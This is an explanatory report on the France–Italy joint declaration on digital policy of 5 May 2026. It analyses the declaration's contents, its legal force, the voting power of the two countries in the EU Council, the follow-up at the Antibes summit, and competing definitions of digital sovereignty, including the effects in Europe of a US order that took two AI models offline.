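# The France–Italy declaration on AI and digital sovereignty of 5 May 2026

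## The signing in Paris and the treaty behind it

*A Shared European Digital Agenda* is a joint declaration on digital policy that ministers Adolfo Urso of Italy and Anne Le Hénanff of France signed in Paris on 5 May 2026. Its 28 numbered paragraphs set out the ministers' common positions on artificial intelligence (AI), telecommunications, quantum technology, European value chains and the protection of minors online. A value chain is all the steps and suppliers a technology needs, from research to the finished service. Most of the positions concern European Union (EU) laws that were not yet final. The ministers tie the declaration to the Quirinal Treaty, the agreement on closer cooperation that France and Italy signed in 2021.

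Urso heads Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, which handles industrial policy and telecommunications. Le Hénanff ranks a step lower, as a minister delegate, who in a French government runs one portfolio under a full minister. Her portfolio is AI and the digital sector, and she serves under the minister for the economy, finance and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026) records that she discussed her plans for the portfolio with a parliamentary committee in January. Digital sovereignty, a term the declaration also uses, is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to decide for itself how to develop, use and control digital technology.

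The declaration contains no personal statement by either minister. The French Treasury's office in Rome reported the signing in its bulletin of 1 June, Direction générale du Trésor's *Brèves d'Italie* (2026), and presented it mainly as a way to get more businesses using AI and other new technology. The bulletin's list of subjects closely follows the declaration's headings, but where the ministers wrote about value chains and European preference (rules that favour European products or suppliers in public purchasing or public funding), the bulletin has only the promotion of technological development. It omits European preference, which is probably the most contentious idea in the declaration.

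Both ministers spoke about the wider agenda in the weeks that followed. At a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris on 29 May, Le Hénanff said that governments shared a duty to ensure that digital technology brings growth and sovereignty, earns people's trust and keeps them safe, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Italia-Francia* reports that Urso told a business forum on 25 June that Europe must grow large industrial champions and should care more about competition with the outside world than about competition within its own borders. He named AI as one of the fields where such champions could emerge. On the same day, after talks with Le Hénanff's superior, Roland Lescure, Urso said that Rome and Paris had to give joint strategic direction on Europe's main industrial questions, according to Italian Network's *IMPRESE ITALIANE NEL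 MONDO* (2026).

### The Quirinal Treaty

France and Germany signed a treaty of this kind, the Élysée Treaty, in 1963 and supplemented it at Aachen in 2019. France had no comparable treaty with Italy, although the two economies are closely linked. (Trade between them reached a record of more than €112 billion in 2025, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Meloni*.) Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Paolo Gentiloni, then Italy's prime minister, announced the plan for a treaty in 2017. The plan stalled when a coalition hostile to Macron took office in Rome the next year, and by February 2019 relations were bad enough for France to recall its ambassador. Work resumed in earnest only after Mario Draghi became prime minister in 2021.

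In March 2021 Vittorio Colao, Draghi's minister for innovation, met Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister. They agreed that Covid-19 had shown the need for more European strategic autonomy, meaning the EU's ability to act in important fields without depending on countries outside it. According to the press release of the Ministro per l'Innovazione tecnologica e la Transizione digitale (2021), they also backed joint work on cloud computing and electronics through Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs), which involve several EU states and may receive more state aid than the usual rules allow. So the digital part of the Franco-Italian relationship, and much of its vocabulary, is older than the treaty.

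Macron and Draghi signed the treaty on 26 November 2021 at the Quirinal Palace in Rome, the residence of the Italian president, and it took effect in February 2023. Its 13 articles cover areas including foreign policy, defence, migration, space, education, culture and the shared border. Article 5 deals with economic, industrial and digital cooperation. In it, the two governments commit to making investment in each other's countries easier, developing joint projects for firms of every size, and working together on European value chains. They also commit to deepening cooperation in fields such as cloud computing, AI, cybersecurity, 5G and 6G, and quantum technology, with European digital sovereignty as a stated purpose, and to working for better regulation at EU level. The commitment on regulation is the most directly relevant to the 2026 declaration, which consists largely of opinions about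 EU regulation.

Article 5 sets a direction and leaves the content to be decided at later meetings, of which the treaty provides for several kinds. The two governments hold a summit every year, as they did long before the treaty, and the one at Antibes on 25 June 2026 was the thirty-sixth. The *Dichiarazione congiunta (2026)*, issued there, calls the treaty a cornerstone of their relations. At least once a quarter, a minister from one country is to attend a cabinet meeting of the other. There is also a committee on cooperation between the border regions, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Italy* reports that ministers discussed rail and road links, schooling and water management at its third session. Ministers can also extend the treaty by adding texts to it. At Antibes, the two foreign ministers signed a declaration on the seas that, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Tajani signs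 two declarations with Minister Barrot*, reinforces the maritime part of the treaty.

The important channel for industry and technology is the regular meeting of the economic ministers. Urso and Le Maire (2023) issued the first joint text of this series, *Una visione condivisa per una strategia industriale dell'UE*, in Rome on 3 March 2023, a month after the treaty took effect. They wrote that they were building on the treaty to deepen bilateral cooperation and argue for an effective EU industrial policy. A second meeting followed on 24 July 2025. In *A Shared Agenda for Industry and Competitiveness in Europe* (Martin and Urso, 2026), Urso and Sébastien Martin, the French minister delegate for industry, count their meeting of 3 March 2026 as the third. Six days later Urso and Philippe Baptiste, the French minister responsible for research and space, published a declaration on space cooperation.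 The digital declaration of 5 May was Urso's third joint declaration in nine weeks, each with a different French minister, so its signing looks more like part of a fairly busy routine than a singular event.

The first text in the series shows how the routine works. Two large member states agree on a position and publish it while the EU is still deciding. In 2023 EU governments were arguing over how far to relax the rules on state aid, the subsidies that governments give to companies. Ten member states had sent a joint letter on the subject the day before Urso and Le Maire met. Unlike those ten, France and Italy favoured adjusting the rules, and their four-page paper welcomed a temporary framework that the Commission had proposed, as Agence Europe's *Bruno Le Maire and Adolfo Urso defend Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework* reports. The Commission adopted the framework six days later,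 on 9 March, but it was already moving in that direction, so the adoption is weak evidence that the paper had any influence.

### A guide to the 28 paragraphs

The declaration has 23 paragraphs of text. Its numbering runs to 28 because five of the numbers (7, 9, 17, 19 and 25) belong to headings.

| Paragraphs | Subject | What the ministers support or promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Opening aims | To align French and Italian positions on EU digital policy |
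| 7–8 | AI and high-performance computing | Joint projects to bring AI into healthcare, energy and manufacturing, with a start planned for early 2027 |
| 9–16 | Telecommunications | Changes to the proposed Digital Networks Act, above all on licences to use radio frequencies |
| 17–18 | Quantum technology | Adequate funding and a regulatory framework in the future Quantum Act |
| 19–24 | Value chains | A framework for European preference in strategic sectors |
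| 25–28 | Protection of minors | An EU-wide digital age of majority, and reliable age checks by online platforms |

A digital age of majority is the minimum age for using social media, either without a parent's consent or at all, depending on the proposal.

The declaration divides its space unevenly among its subjects. AI comes first and has a single paragraph. High-performance computing, the use of very powerful computers for research and for training AI models, appears only in that chapter's heading. Telecommunications has seven paragraphs, more than any other subject, and they contain the declaration's sharpest language, with Urso and Le Hénanff saying that they "express strong concerns" about the Commission's proposal. On quantum technology they are supportive and brief. The five paragraphs on value chains read more like an essay than the rest. In them, the ministers first present an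 argument about why Europe's small technology firms so rarely grow large, then turn cautiously to European preference, referring back to the approach in the March industry declaration.

In the opening paragraphs, the ministers call it "critical to align our positions", both to advance discussions among member states and to respond to the Commission's digital initiatives. Their general aims are for EU decisions to meet the targets of the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital goals for 2030. They also want those decisions to deepen the single market, reduce the administrative burden on companies and strengthen strategic autonomy. Finally, they want to promote bilateral partnerships, which they regard as essential to European value chains.

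Urso and Le Hénanff start from the outcomes of an informal European Council on 12 February 2026, when the EU's heads of state or government met at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, to discuss competitiveness. The European Council sets the Union's general direction but passes no laws. Its informal meetings do not adopt formal conclusions, so the ministers had some freedom in deciding what the outcomes were. They list competitiveness, simpler regulation, a deeper single market, investment and innovation, and strategic autonomy. An account of the leaders' talks given to members of the Assemblée nationale contains several of the same items. It also includes more closely integrated capital markets, and competition rules under which European firms could grow to global scale.

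Italy also worked with Germany. For the same February meeting, Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and German chancellor Friedrich Merz had prepared a joint paper on competitiveness to send to the Commission, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Meloni-Merz summit, Italy and Germany reach agreement*. In March, the European Council approved an agenda called "One Europe, One Market", as Urso recalled in June. Ministers from D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries, soon cited the same agenda in their *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026) and made their own case for digital sovereignty "in an open manner".

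### How an EU law is made

Most of the declaration is meant to influence EU laws, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has almost the sole right to propose. A proposal goes to the European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states sit (it is separate from the European Council of national leaders). Each body can amend the text, which becomes law only when both have adopted the same version, usually after their negotiators have worked out a compromise in talks with the Commission. A regulation then applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets goals that each state has to write into its own law.

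The European Parliament can ask for a law but cannot formally propose one. On 22 January 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted a resolution calling for a comprehensive industrial policy to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign digital technology. Such a resolution requires the Commission to respond but not to legislate. Governments are in a similar position before a proposal exists. They can lobby the Commission, publicly or privately, and a joint declaration is one way to do so. Urso and Le Hénanff were at this stage with the Quantum Act, which the Commission was still preparing.

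The Digital Networks Act had gone further. As the French senator Vincent Louault explains, the Commission presented it on 21 January 2026 as a regulation that would replace, among other laws, the directive on which national telecoms rules were then based. Louault had tabled a Senate resolution on whether the proposal respects subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. National parliaments have eight weeks to object on those grounds. In the Council, the French and Italian governments can seek amendments and then vote on the proposal.

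France and Italy cannot pass or block most EU laws on their own. The Council passes these laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law normally takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population between them. France and Italy together have about 28 per cent. With Germany they would be well past 35 per cent, but they would still need a fourth state.

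## What the declaration commits the two governments to

The declaration is a political text and creates no legal obligations for France or Italy. If either government abandoned it, the other could object but would have no legal claim. This conclusion needs some argument because the ministers repeatedly use the word "commit" and the declaration has no clause on its legal force.

### The legal test

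A treaty is an agreement governed by international law, so a state that breaks one owes the other party a remedy. In a political declaration, governments set out a shared view or plan that they can enforce only through political pressure. A document's title does not reliably show which of the two it is. In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice ruled by 14 votes to one that a "Convention" Gabon had invoked in a border dispute was not a treaty. In an earlier case between Somalia and Kenya, the court found that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty, although governments often use that title for texts they do not want to be binding.

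Whether the declaration is legally binding depends on whether the two governments intended it to be. Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a law firm's summary of the Gabon judgment, quotes the International Court of Justice's view that this intention "is necessary for an instrument to constitute a treaty". The closest precedent for a text like the declaration is the court's *Aegean Sea continental shelf* (1978), in which Greece relied on a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers to bring a dispute with Turkey over the Aegean seabed. The court held that the document's form was not conclusive and read it in context. It decided that the prime ministers had not meant to accept its jurisdiction, so the communiqué gave Greece no right to bring the case.

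The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on how to distinguish such texts from treaties. Mathias Forteau, who leads the work, concluded in his second report that there is no presumption either way. Outward signs, such as the terms used, are evidence of what the parties intended. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, quotes the draft conclusions that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. Under these, an explicit statement that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show intention, and without one a reader has to assess the relevant signs as a whole. The Commission has yet to list those signs. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported as chair of the drafting committee that the drafts cover agreements between ministries. He also reported that some members warned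 that a text is not binding merely because it lacks a "not binding" clause. The ministers' silence on the point therefore does not show whether the declaration is binding.

Until the Commission's list appears, an older one will do. In the Institut de Droit International's *International Texts of Legal Import in the Mutual Relations of their Authors* (1983), the rapporteur, Michel Virally, named three things to examine: the wording, the circumstances in which the parties adopted the text, and their behaviour afterwards. (The institute, a learned society of international lawyers, published his conclusions without adopting them.)

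The declaration is clearly not legally binding. The word "commit" could support a binding reading, but most of the verbs express opinion or advocacy, such as "believe", "support", "emphasise" and "take note". The text includes nothing on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, which treaties usually cover. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can sign treaties by virtue of their office, but other ministers normally need written authority, known as full powers, and Urso and Le Hénanff mention none. At Antibes, the two governments later referred to the text as an agenda and drew no obligations from it.

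The reference to the Quirinal Treaty does not change the result. In paragraph 2, Urso and Le Hénanff reaffirm their commitment to "the undertakings made since the entry into force of the Quirinal Treaty". This refers to the political record built up since 2023, and the ministers do not say that they are adopting the declaration under the treaty or adding to the treaty. The economic ministers' meetings have also usually produced joint declarations since 2023.

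The treaty is binding despite its vague language. Virally counted duties to cooperate, negotiate or consult as legal obligations, and a third party can judge whether a state has performed them in good faith. So France and Italy have a legal duty to work together on digital matters, but it comes from Article 5 of the treaty and predates the May 2026 declaration. That duty could hardly oblige either government to hold a particular position on radio licences.

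The declaration could still have two modest legal effects. Fife noted that a non-binding agreement can serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty between them, so the declaration might help to interpret Article 5 if France and Italy disagreed about it. Virally also held that good faith applies to political commitments, and that a state can lose its freedom to back out if it made a promise look legally binding and another state relied on it (estoppel). Santalova reports that members of the Commission were wary of applying estoppel to non-binding texts. In any case, Italy would struggle to show that it had spent money because of a French promise that names no project or sum.

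### How firm the promises are

The declaration has no legal force, so its commitments are political. Some of its sentences commit the two governments to a good deal more than others.

| Strength | Paragraphs | Typical wording | What it asks of the two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to act together | 6, 8, 18, 28 | "we commit to jointly addressing the following priority areas" | Some visible joint work |
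| Position on an EU proposal | 10–16 | "the issuance of licenses must remain at the national level" | To argue for this in Brussels |
| Support for an idea | 27 | "we fully support the introduction of an EU digital age of majority" | Not to oppose it, and preferably to promote it |
| Openness | 24 | "are open to define in the forthcoming weeks a framework" | To be willing to talk |

Even the promises at the top of the table are easy to keep. In paragraph 18, the two countries say they "will cooperate" on the EU's existing quantum strategy and follow the preparation of a law, which officials in both capitals would do anyway. In paragraph 8, they promise to support joint AI projects without saying how many or in what form. The most specific promise is probably in paragraph 28, where the ministers undertake to exchange good practice on age checks with each other and any other willing member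 state. They also undertake to create a common European system of signs to make the checks easier for users, and it will at least be possible to see in two years whether the signs exist.

In the sharply worded paragraphs on telecommunications, the ministers write that licences "must" remain national, but this is a demand on the EU. It commits France and Italy only in that later voting for the opposite would embarrass them. The tone varies within those paragraphs too. The ministers suggest only that "further reflection may be warranted" on the proposed 12-month limit for removing harmful interference, meaning radio signals that seriously disturb a service entitled to use the same or a nearby frequency.

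Only two sentences give a time for action, and neither makes a firm commitment. The ministers are "aiming" to begin the AI projects in "early 2027" and are "open" to a framework for European preference "in the forthcoming weeks". The declaration sets no budget, and the ministers want the EU's Quantum Act to secure the "adequate funding" mentioned in paragraph 18. The declaration also names no body to carry out the work and sets no date for reviewing progress. The two governments were more specific about defence at Antibes, where their defence ministers signed a roadmap for 2026–2031 and the two sides agreed to set up a joint committee on the defence industry.

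### What two large states can do in the Council

The best reason to take the declaration seriously is the size of the countries behind it. The voting figures for 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), give France 15.18 per cent of the EU's population and Italy 13.19 per cent, which makes 28.37 per cent together. That leaves them two states and a little over 6.63 percentage points short of a blocking minority of four states with more than 35 per cent. (Any 13 states can also block a law, whatever their size, because only 14 are then left to vote in favour, one too few.)

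Adding Germany (18.47 per cent of the EU's population), Spain (10.86) or Poland (8.29) would take France and Italy past 35 per cent, and the fourth member could then be as small as Malta. Without any of those three, France and Italy could still pass 35 per cent with any two of Romania, the Netherlands and Belgium. Romania and Czechia would leave them about 29,000 people short.

A blocking minority rarely has to vote a proposal down. Governments in the Council usually negotiate until nearly all of them can accept the text, and a presidency that sees a blocking minority forming has good reason to offer changes. When two large states object early and publicly, other governments learn where they might find allies. This is useful on telecommunications, where France and Italy want to stop or soften parts of an existing proposal.

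The two governments' combined share of the EU population helps them much less when they want new legislation. To pass a law, they would need the support of at least 13 other states with a further 36.63 per cent of the population, as well as a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament. This applies to the EU digital age of majority and to the rules the ministers want in the Quantum Act.

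This arithmetic also assumes that France and Italy vote together, which the declaration does not commit them to do. The ministers want to align their positions, but governments often trade concessions in EU negotiations, and either one could give way on radio licences in return for something it cares about more. The whole French government, not a minister delegate alone, decides how France votes in the Council. France also elects a president in the spring of 2027, a few months at most after the AI projects are meant to start, and the Italian parliament elected in 2022 ends its term that autumn. New governments would not have to follow the declaration.

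The two ministers presumably held these views before they signed the declaration, so it seems a later joint vote would not show that the declaration had caused it. The declaration is still useful in a limited way. Other governments now know what two large states object to in the telecoms proposal, and officials in Paris and Rome have an agreed text to start from when they draft amendments. Its usefulness depends on both governments continuing to want the same things.

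### The Antibes summit

President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni took up the declaration seven weeks after the signing, when they met at Antibes on 25 June 2026. Startmag's *This is how France and Italy are revitalizing their partnership* counted seven intergovernmental agreements and more than 300 participating companies. The meeting focused on defence, space, nuclear energy and infrastructure. Digital policy takes up four of the 57 paragraphs in the meeting's joint declaration and is the eleventh of 15 chapters in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration conjointe franco-italienne* (2026).

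In paragraph 14 of the *Dichiarazione congiunta*, the governments cite the digital agenda of 5 May and the industry agenda of 3 March and say they will continue their joint efforts. They then single out cars, energy-intensive industry, critical raw materials, semiconductors and net-zero industries. All of these except semiconductors belong to the March text, so the paragraph adds little to the digital agenda beyond citing it.

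The digital chapter, paragraphs 36 to 39, is more substantial. The governments repeat the general aims of the May declaration and add the aim of strengthening start-ups, partly through bilateral schemes. On AI, they name and support two European initiatives, one of them an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). They repeat that the debate on European preference should be proportionate, gradual and based on evidence, but do not mention the framework that the ministers had been open to defining within weeks.

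Paragraph 38 has no counterpart in the May text. In it, the governments treat where Europeans store, process and manage data as a question of sovereignty. They want the most sensitive data to have the highest protection against all risks, including laws under which non-EU countries claim access to data held abroad. They urge the EU to create a credible mechanism for this through the revision of the Cybersecurity Act and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. They also promise to keep supporting a consortium of European states that develops digital commons, meaning open tools and resources that anyone can use.

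The leaders said little about telecommunications. The Antibes declaration lists it among the fields in which Europe should build capacity, and a chapter on space deals with satellite frequencies, but the text never mentions the Digital Networks Act. The ministers' strongest complaint in May therefore did not reach the summit text. The leaders may have left this technical file to the responsible ministers. They did add that deepening the single market should respect "essential national competences" ("competenze nazionali essenziali"). The phrase is broad enough to cover the licensing of radio frequencies, although they do not apply it to that. They attached a similar reservation to the digital age of majority, which the ministers had supported in May as an EU measure without mentioning national powers.

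Paragraph 39 contains the chapter's only new arrangement. France and Italy "will establish" a bilateral dialogue on digital and cyber matters. This is a firmer promise than most in the May declaration because it requires the governments to create something, but they give no date for a first meeting, no lead ministry and no agenda. They give more detail on space, specifying that consultations will be periodic and listing the subjects.

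The foreign ministries may run the dialogue. Its stated purpose is to encourage a coordinated "Team Europe" approach, a label the EU uses mainly for joint action abroad. At the same summit, the foreign ministers, Antonio Tajani and Jean-Noël Barrot, signed a declaration of intent for their ministries to cooperate more closely. According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that declaration provides for exchanges of experience on innovation, digital technologies and cyber security. If the foreign ministries do run the dialogue, it will not necessarily give Urso and Le Hénanff the follow-up body that their own text lacks.

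Decode39's *Macron and Meloni strengthen strategic ties at Franco-Italian summit* left open whether the momentum from Antibes would lead to lasting agreement on policy, and noted that the two governments still differed on migration and on sending European forces to Ukraine after a peace deal. The digital dialogue would be one small test of this, but it is unclear whether it has met. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December 2026, although officials often meet without announcing it.

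## What digital sovereignty means

Urso and Le Hénanff define neither "digital sovereignty" nor "strategic autonomy", although much of the declaration depends on both. Digital sovereignty appears in paragraph 2, as a subject of earlier Franco-Italian undertakings, and in paragraph 8, where the ministers call it urgent and expect AI projects to deliver "gains of productivity and sovereignty". Strategic autonomy appears four times, once in the same sentence as digital sovereignty, with no indication of how the two differ.

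Strategic autonomy is an older and broader term than digital sovereignty. European governments first used it in defence, to mean the ability to run a military operation without American help, and later extended it to trade, energy and technology. It usually describes the EU as a whole. Digital sovereignty concerns only digital technology. It covers the supply of a technology and also who controls it, meaning who writes its rules, who can change it and who can switch it off. Smaller bodies can have it too. A hospital has a measure of digital sovereignty if it can move its records from one cloud company (a firm that rents out storage and computing power over the internet) to another within a week, but it would be odd to say that the hospital has strategic autonomy.

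### Two official definitions

All 27 EU governments agreed on a definition in the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, issued in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Le Hénanff signed for France. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation in the Italian prime minister's office, signed for Italy rather than Urso.

The Berlin text contains two definitions of digital sovereignty. The signatories first describe it as the ability "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions". A paragraph later, they describe it as the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies. A state can have one of these abilities without the other. A government may regulate a foreign service very strictly and still have nothing to replace it with. A small country may have plenty of suppliers to choose from but little power over any of them. The signatories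 also want people and businesses to be able to act "without undue reliance on external actors", but they give no test for when reliance becomes undue.

The text's loose wording made it easy to sign, and the only recorded disagreement is over one phrase. The signatories want to strengthen digital sovereignty "in an open manner". In a footnote that Italy did not join, France and Germany decline to use that phrase and call instead for digital sovereignty together with an open digital ecosystem. Their version applies "open" to the ecosystem rather than to sovereignty, which removes a qualification that other governments could later cite against measures favouring European firms.

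Seven months later, the French and German governments published a more exact definition. Their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), dated 17 June, defines digital sovereignty as the ability to create, supply, use, modify and control digital technology, including hardware, independently and securely. The purpose is for the EU, a state, a public administration or a private organisation to keep the final say over its own processes. The paper is not legally binding and leaves out defence and national security. It divides the definition into six dimensions to make it usable.

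| Dimension | What the two governments look for |
|---|---|
| Implementing and enforcing | A provider whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under some conditions, in a trusted partner state; openness about owners and dependencies; limits on foreign access to data |
| Designing, deploying and using | Researchers, firms and users in Europe who master the main technologies |
| Creating economic value | Research, skilled jobs and suppliers located in the EU |
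| Protecting data | The highest standards for the most sensitive data, including against non-EU laws |
| Substitutability and interoperability | The ability to change provider within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost |
| Resilient infrastructure | Data centres, computing power, networks and energy that Europe can rely on |

A buyer's requirements should depend on the risk, so a tax authority's database would face stricter ones than a museum's ticket system. The governments also allow strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another. This keeps the scheme workable, since almost no product on sale today would do well on all six dimensions. But a provider could offset foreign ownership with good encryption and many jobs in Europe, leaving the buyer with a well-rated service that a foreign government could still cut off. The paper contains no weights or minimum scores, so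 two careful buyers could rate the same service quite differently.

The economic value dimension fits the definition least well. An American company may employ thousands of engineers in Paris or Milan and still be subject to the US government's authority. Governments have good reason to want jobs and research, which may help Europe build its own suppliers over many years, but they are weak evidence of who controls a given service now.

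Italy took no part in the Franco-German paper. According to MLex's *Germany, France agree definition of digital sovereignty, relaunch tech forum* (2026), France and Germany want other EU countries to back their definition and write it into legislation. eco, the German internet industry's association, welcomed the criteria and asked for common European rules instead of separate national ones. Until Italy accepts the Franco-German definition, France and Italy share only the Berlin one.

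### Self-sufficiency, protectionism and data protection

In Berlin, the signatories called self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". Making everything at home would be very expensive and would not guarantee control, because a single domestic supplier can fail, raise its prices or fall behind. A sovereign user needs a workable alternative to its current supplier. Two competing suppliers in different foreign countries may serve a user better than one weak supplier at home.

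Protectionism is harder to separate from sovereignty. All the governments concerned deny that they intend it, but a rule such as "buy from a company based in the EU" can protect both a country from blackmail and a company from competition. A more useful test than motive is whether the rule applies only where losing the service would do serious harm, and whether a foreign supplier could satisfy it by removing the danger. A strict rule for the software that runs a power grid could pass this test, but a rule that awards points for local jobs, whatever the product, probably could not.

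Data protection has a different aim from digital sovereignty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over information about themselves. It binds European and foreign companies alike, and a company's nationality does not determine whether it complies. The regulation does not cover a manufacturer's designs, which are not personal data, or guarantee customers that a service will remain available.

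### The argument for supporting European technology

In paragraphs 20 to 22, Urso and Le Hénanff come closest to explaining why digital sovereignty matters. They argue that digital technology is now part of every industry, so any dependency or disruption affects the whole economy. They add that most European technology companies are small and rarely reach the size of the global giants, whose services become more useful as more people join them. Without targeted support, they say, Europe will therefore keep inventing things that others profit from. They conclude that Europe should strengthen its value chains, and then they turn to rules favouring European suppliers.

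Europe buys most of its digital technology abroad. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reported to the European Commission in September 2024 that the EU relied on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers held about 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017.

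The figures for chips and AI models are no better. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported in 2025 that the EU accounted for just under 10 per cent of the world's chip value chain in 2022. The Commission expected this share to reach 11.7 per cent by 2030, against an official target of 20. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Governments are still trying to change this. The French presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI, on 2 December 2026, the same day as Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

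Market shares measure how much Europe buys from outsiders, but the danger it faces depends on whether a supplier could cut it off, whether the supplier would want to, and how soon customers could find a replacement. American and Asian chipmakers also depend on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The ministers' claim that "any" dependency harms the economy is too strong. The French and German governments speak of "critical dependencies", which is a better target, although someone still has to decide which ones are critical.

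The ministers observe that most European technology companies have fewer than 250 employees. This is true but proves little, because the same holds for most companies in nearly every industry and country, including the United States. (The Franco-German paper contains almost the same passage, with a reference to the Commission's annual report on small firms, so French officials may have reused a draft.) Europe has few very large technology companies, and either of two findings by Draghi would have supported the ministers' case better. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology firms are European, and that nearly 30 per cent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

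The ministers also depart slightly from Draghi's diagnosis. In paragraph 21 they credit him with finding that Europe's main competitiveness gap comes from "its lag in digital transformation", a phrase that usually refers to how far businesses use digital tools. Draghi did worry about that, but his main finding on productivity was that the technology sector itself explained most of the gap with the United States, because America had built the large internet and software companies and Europe had not. The two problems call for different policies. If European factories and hospitals use too little AI, the quickest fix is to buy the best tools available, many of them American, which would deepen the dependence that the ministers want to reduce. If Europe has too few technology producers, it needs to build companies, which is slower and may mean using weaker tools in the meantime.

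Draghi's report backs the ministers' account of the problem much more firmly than their remedy of targeted support, at least until they name the sectors they have in mind. He blamed the shortage of large firms partly on national rules that divide the single market and on a lack of capital for companies that are already growing. General reforms could ease both problems without the state picking any industry. He did recommend public money and public purchasing, but only for some technologies. He judged it too late to build rivals to the biggest American cloud providers, and advised Europe to secure enough cloud capacity of its own for sensitive uses.

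### The withdrawal of two American AI models

A government can quickly end access to a technology. On 12 June 2026, five weeks after the signing in Paris, the American AI company Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after receiving an export-control directive from the US government, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The directive did not explain the security concern behind it. Anthropic complied but objected that the government had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts.

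CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the US directive required Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody to be sure of complying. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Lawfare, an American legal publication, recounted in October that access had returned on 1 July.

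The immediate damage in Europe was probably small. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 to a limited group from the start, so few businesses can have come to depend on either. The warning mattered more than the loss, and Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. The Commission reacted mildly, saying that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Trading partners ask this of each other, but it does not help a customer whose service has stopped.

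Suppose a German engineering firm had built a product on Fable 5. The power to regulate, one half of the Berlin definition of sovereignty, would not have helped, because the EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe but cannot make an American company defy an American order. Free choice, the other half, would have helped only if the firm had prepared another option, and the Berlin text contains no guidance on how to prepare one.

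The Franco-German paper covers this case somewhat better. Its data dimension doesn't apply, since the firm lost the service but kept its data. Its preference for providers with European headquarters would have put the firm beyond the direct reach of this particular order. But the governments would also admit providers from a "trusted international partner state", and before June most of them would surely have counted the United States as one. They do not explain how a state loses that status.

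Substitutability is the dimension that would have protected the firm most cheaply. If its engineers had designed the product to work with several models and tested a second one in advance, they could have switched within days. The replacement could have been an older American model, a French one, or an open-weight model, which users can download and run on their own machines so that no supplier can withdraw it. The firm would have had to accept somewhat lower quality, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which would raise other worries for a cautious buyer.

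A European model would not have removed the dependence entirely either, because European AI companies train and run their models largely on American-designed chips. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports that in August 2025 President Trump threatened to restrict exports of American semiconductors to jurisdictions that tax or regulate digital services. Such restrictions could leave a European company short of chips even if it had a perfect score for ownership.

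### Foreign laws that reach European data

The May declaration does not mention cloud services or where Europeans keep their data, which is surprising because the best-known legal conflict over digital sovereignty concerns both. Under the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the company stores it in Frankfurt or Milan. A European provider with substantial business in the United States may also come under US jurisdiction.

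In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He answered under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. The legal risk is real, but there is little public evidence that American authorities have used their powers against European public bodies. The risk is tolerable for most data, though a government may reasonably decide that it is too high for health records or police files.

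In paragraph 38 of the *Dichiarazione congiunta*, the two governments later called at Antibes for sensitive data to be protected from non-EU laws, a demand missing from the May declaration. Both had already asked for effective protection of such data from "undue external interference" as signatories at Berlin, and France had repeated the point with Germany the week before Antibes. Italy therefore had no objection to the principle in May. A likelier reason for the omission is that in Rome the cybersecurity and digital agencies, not Urso's ministry, are responsible for the rules on public-sector data.

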